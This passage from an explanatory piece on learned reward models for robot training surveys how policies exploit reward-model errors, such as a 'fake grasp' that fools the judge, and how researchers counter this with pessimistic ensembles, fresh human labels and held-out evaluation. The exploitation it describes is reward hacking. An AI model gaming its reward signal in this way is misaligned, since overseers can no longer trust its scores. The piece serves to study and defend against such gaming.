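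In the reported results, REBEL scored about 900 out of a possible 1,000 points on a simulated walking robot, compared with about 500 for PEBBLE. It needed up to 70% less experience than earlier methods to reach the same score. A poor choice of λ lost much of the benefit. A simulated teacher gave all the answers. The experiments measured only the total true reward, so they show that REBEL can learn better walking, but not how much of the gain comes from preventing exploitation.

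Another option is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If three models give the fake grasp 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the policy receives only 0.2, so training no longer favors the fake grasp. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a related method that trains for the worst case among the rewards that could be true. Taking the lowest score helps only when the models disagree. If they all learned from examples with the spoon in front of the face, they may all give a higher score to a spoon behind the head. Hejna and Sadigh used three networks to choose questions, not to restrain the policy, so their results don't show whether taking the lowest score would help.

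The same paper also proposes a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall in true performance. In the cup example, training should stop at six attempts per kept rollout, but the judge's score keeps rising all the way to 50. An engineer therefore can't tell when to stop without some outside information about how wrong the judge might be.

### Asking people again

Fresh human labels can provide that information. Before training, a person who watches ten random rollouts of the cup task has a 40% chance of seeing a fake grasp. After hard training, nearly every rollout contains one. Because exploitation makes the judge's error common, a few labels on the current policy can be more useful than thousands collected earlier. Christiano and colleagues collected new labels throughout training, and their robots and game players did much worse without them.

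Tien and colleagues tested whether this also fixes causal confusion. They took ten rollouts from the newest policy, compared them with one another and with all the original rollouts, retrained the reward model and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The policy still performed poorly, even though the labels came from the true reward. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and a different schedule might have worked, but it shows that fresh, correct labels don't always fix the problem. Fresh labels wouldn't have exposed the fake grasp either, unless the evaluators also got a better view.

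McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model that works well with one policy can fail when researchers reuse it to train a new policy from scratch. Fresh labels correct the reward model's mistakes that one policy reaches, but another policy may reach different ones. This is a particular concern for general reward models, which many laboratories will use with many robots.

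People therefore need to judge each trained policy on new rollouts, and those judgements must stay out of its training. This was how Lee and Liang and their colleagues found out what their rewards had really taught the robots. The number of rollouts limits what such a test can establish. If a person finds no fake grasps in $n$ rollouts, the true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

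$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

That is 14% for 20 rollouts and 5% for 60. If engineers keep adjusting the training until the policy passes, the test gradually becomes another training target, so they need new rollouts, preferably in new scenes.

Tien and colleagues' experiment also suggests a warning sign that is easier to check. An engineer can use the reward model to score both good human demonstrations and the trained policy's rollouts. If the policy scores much higher, either it performs better than the human demonstrators or it is exploiting an error in the reward model. Watching a few of the highest-scoring rollouts from an angle the judge didn't have will often be enough to tell which.
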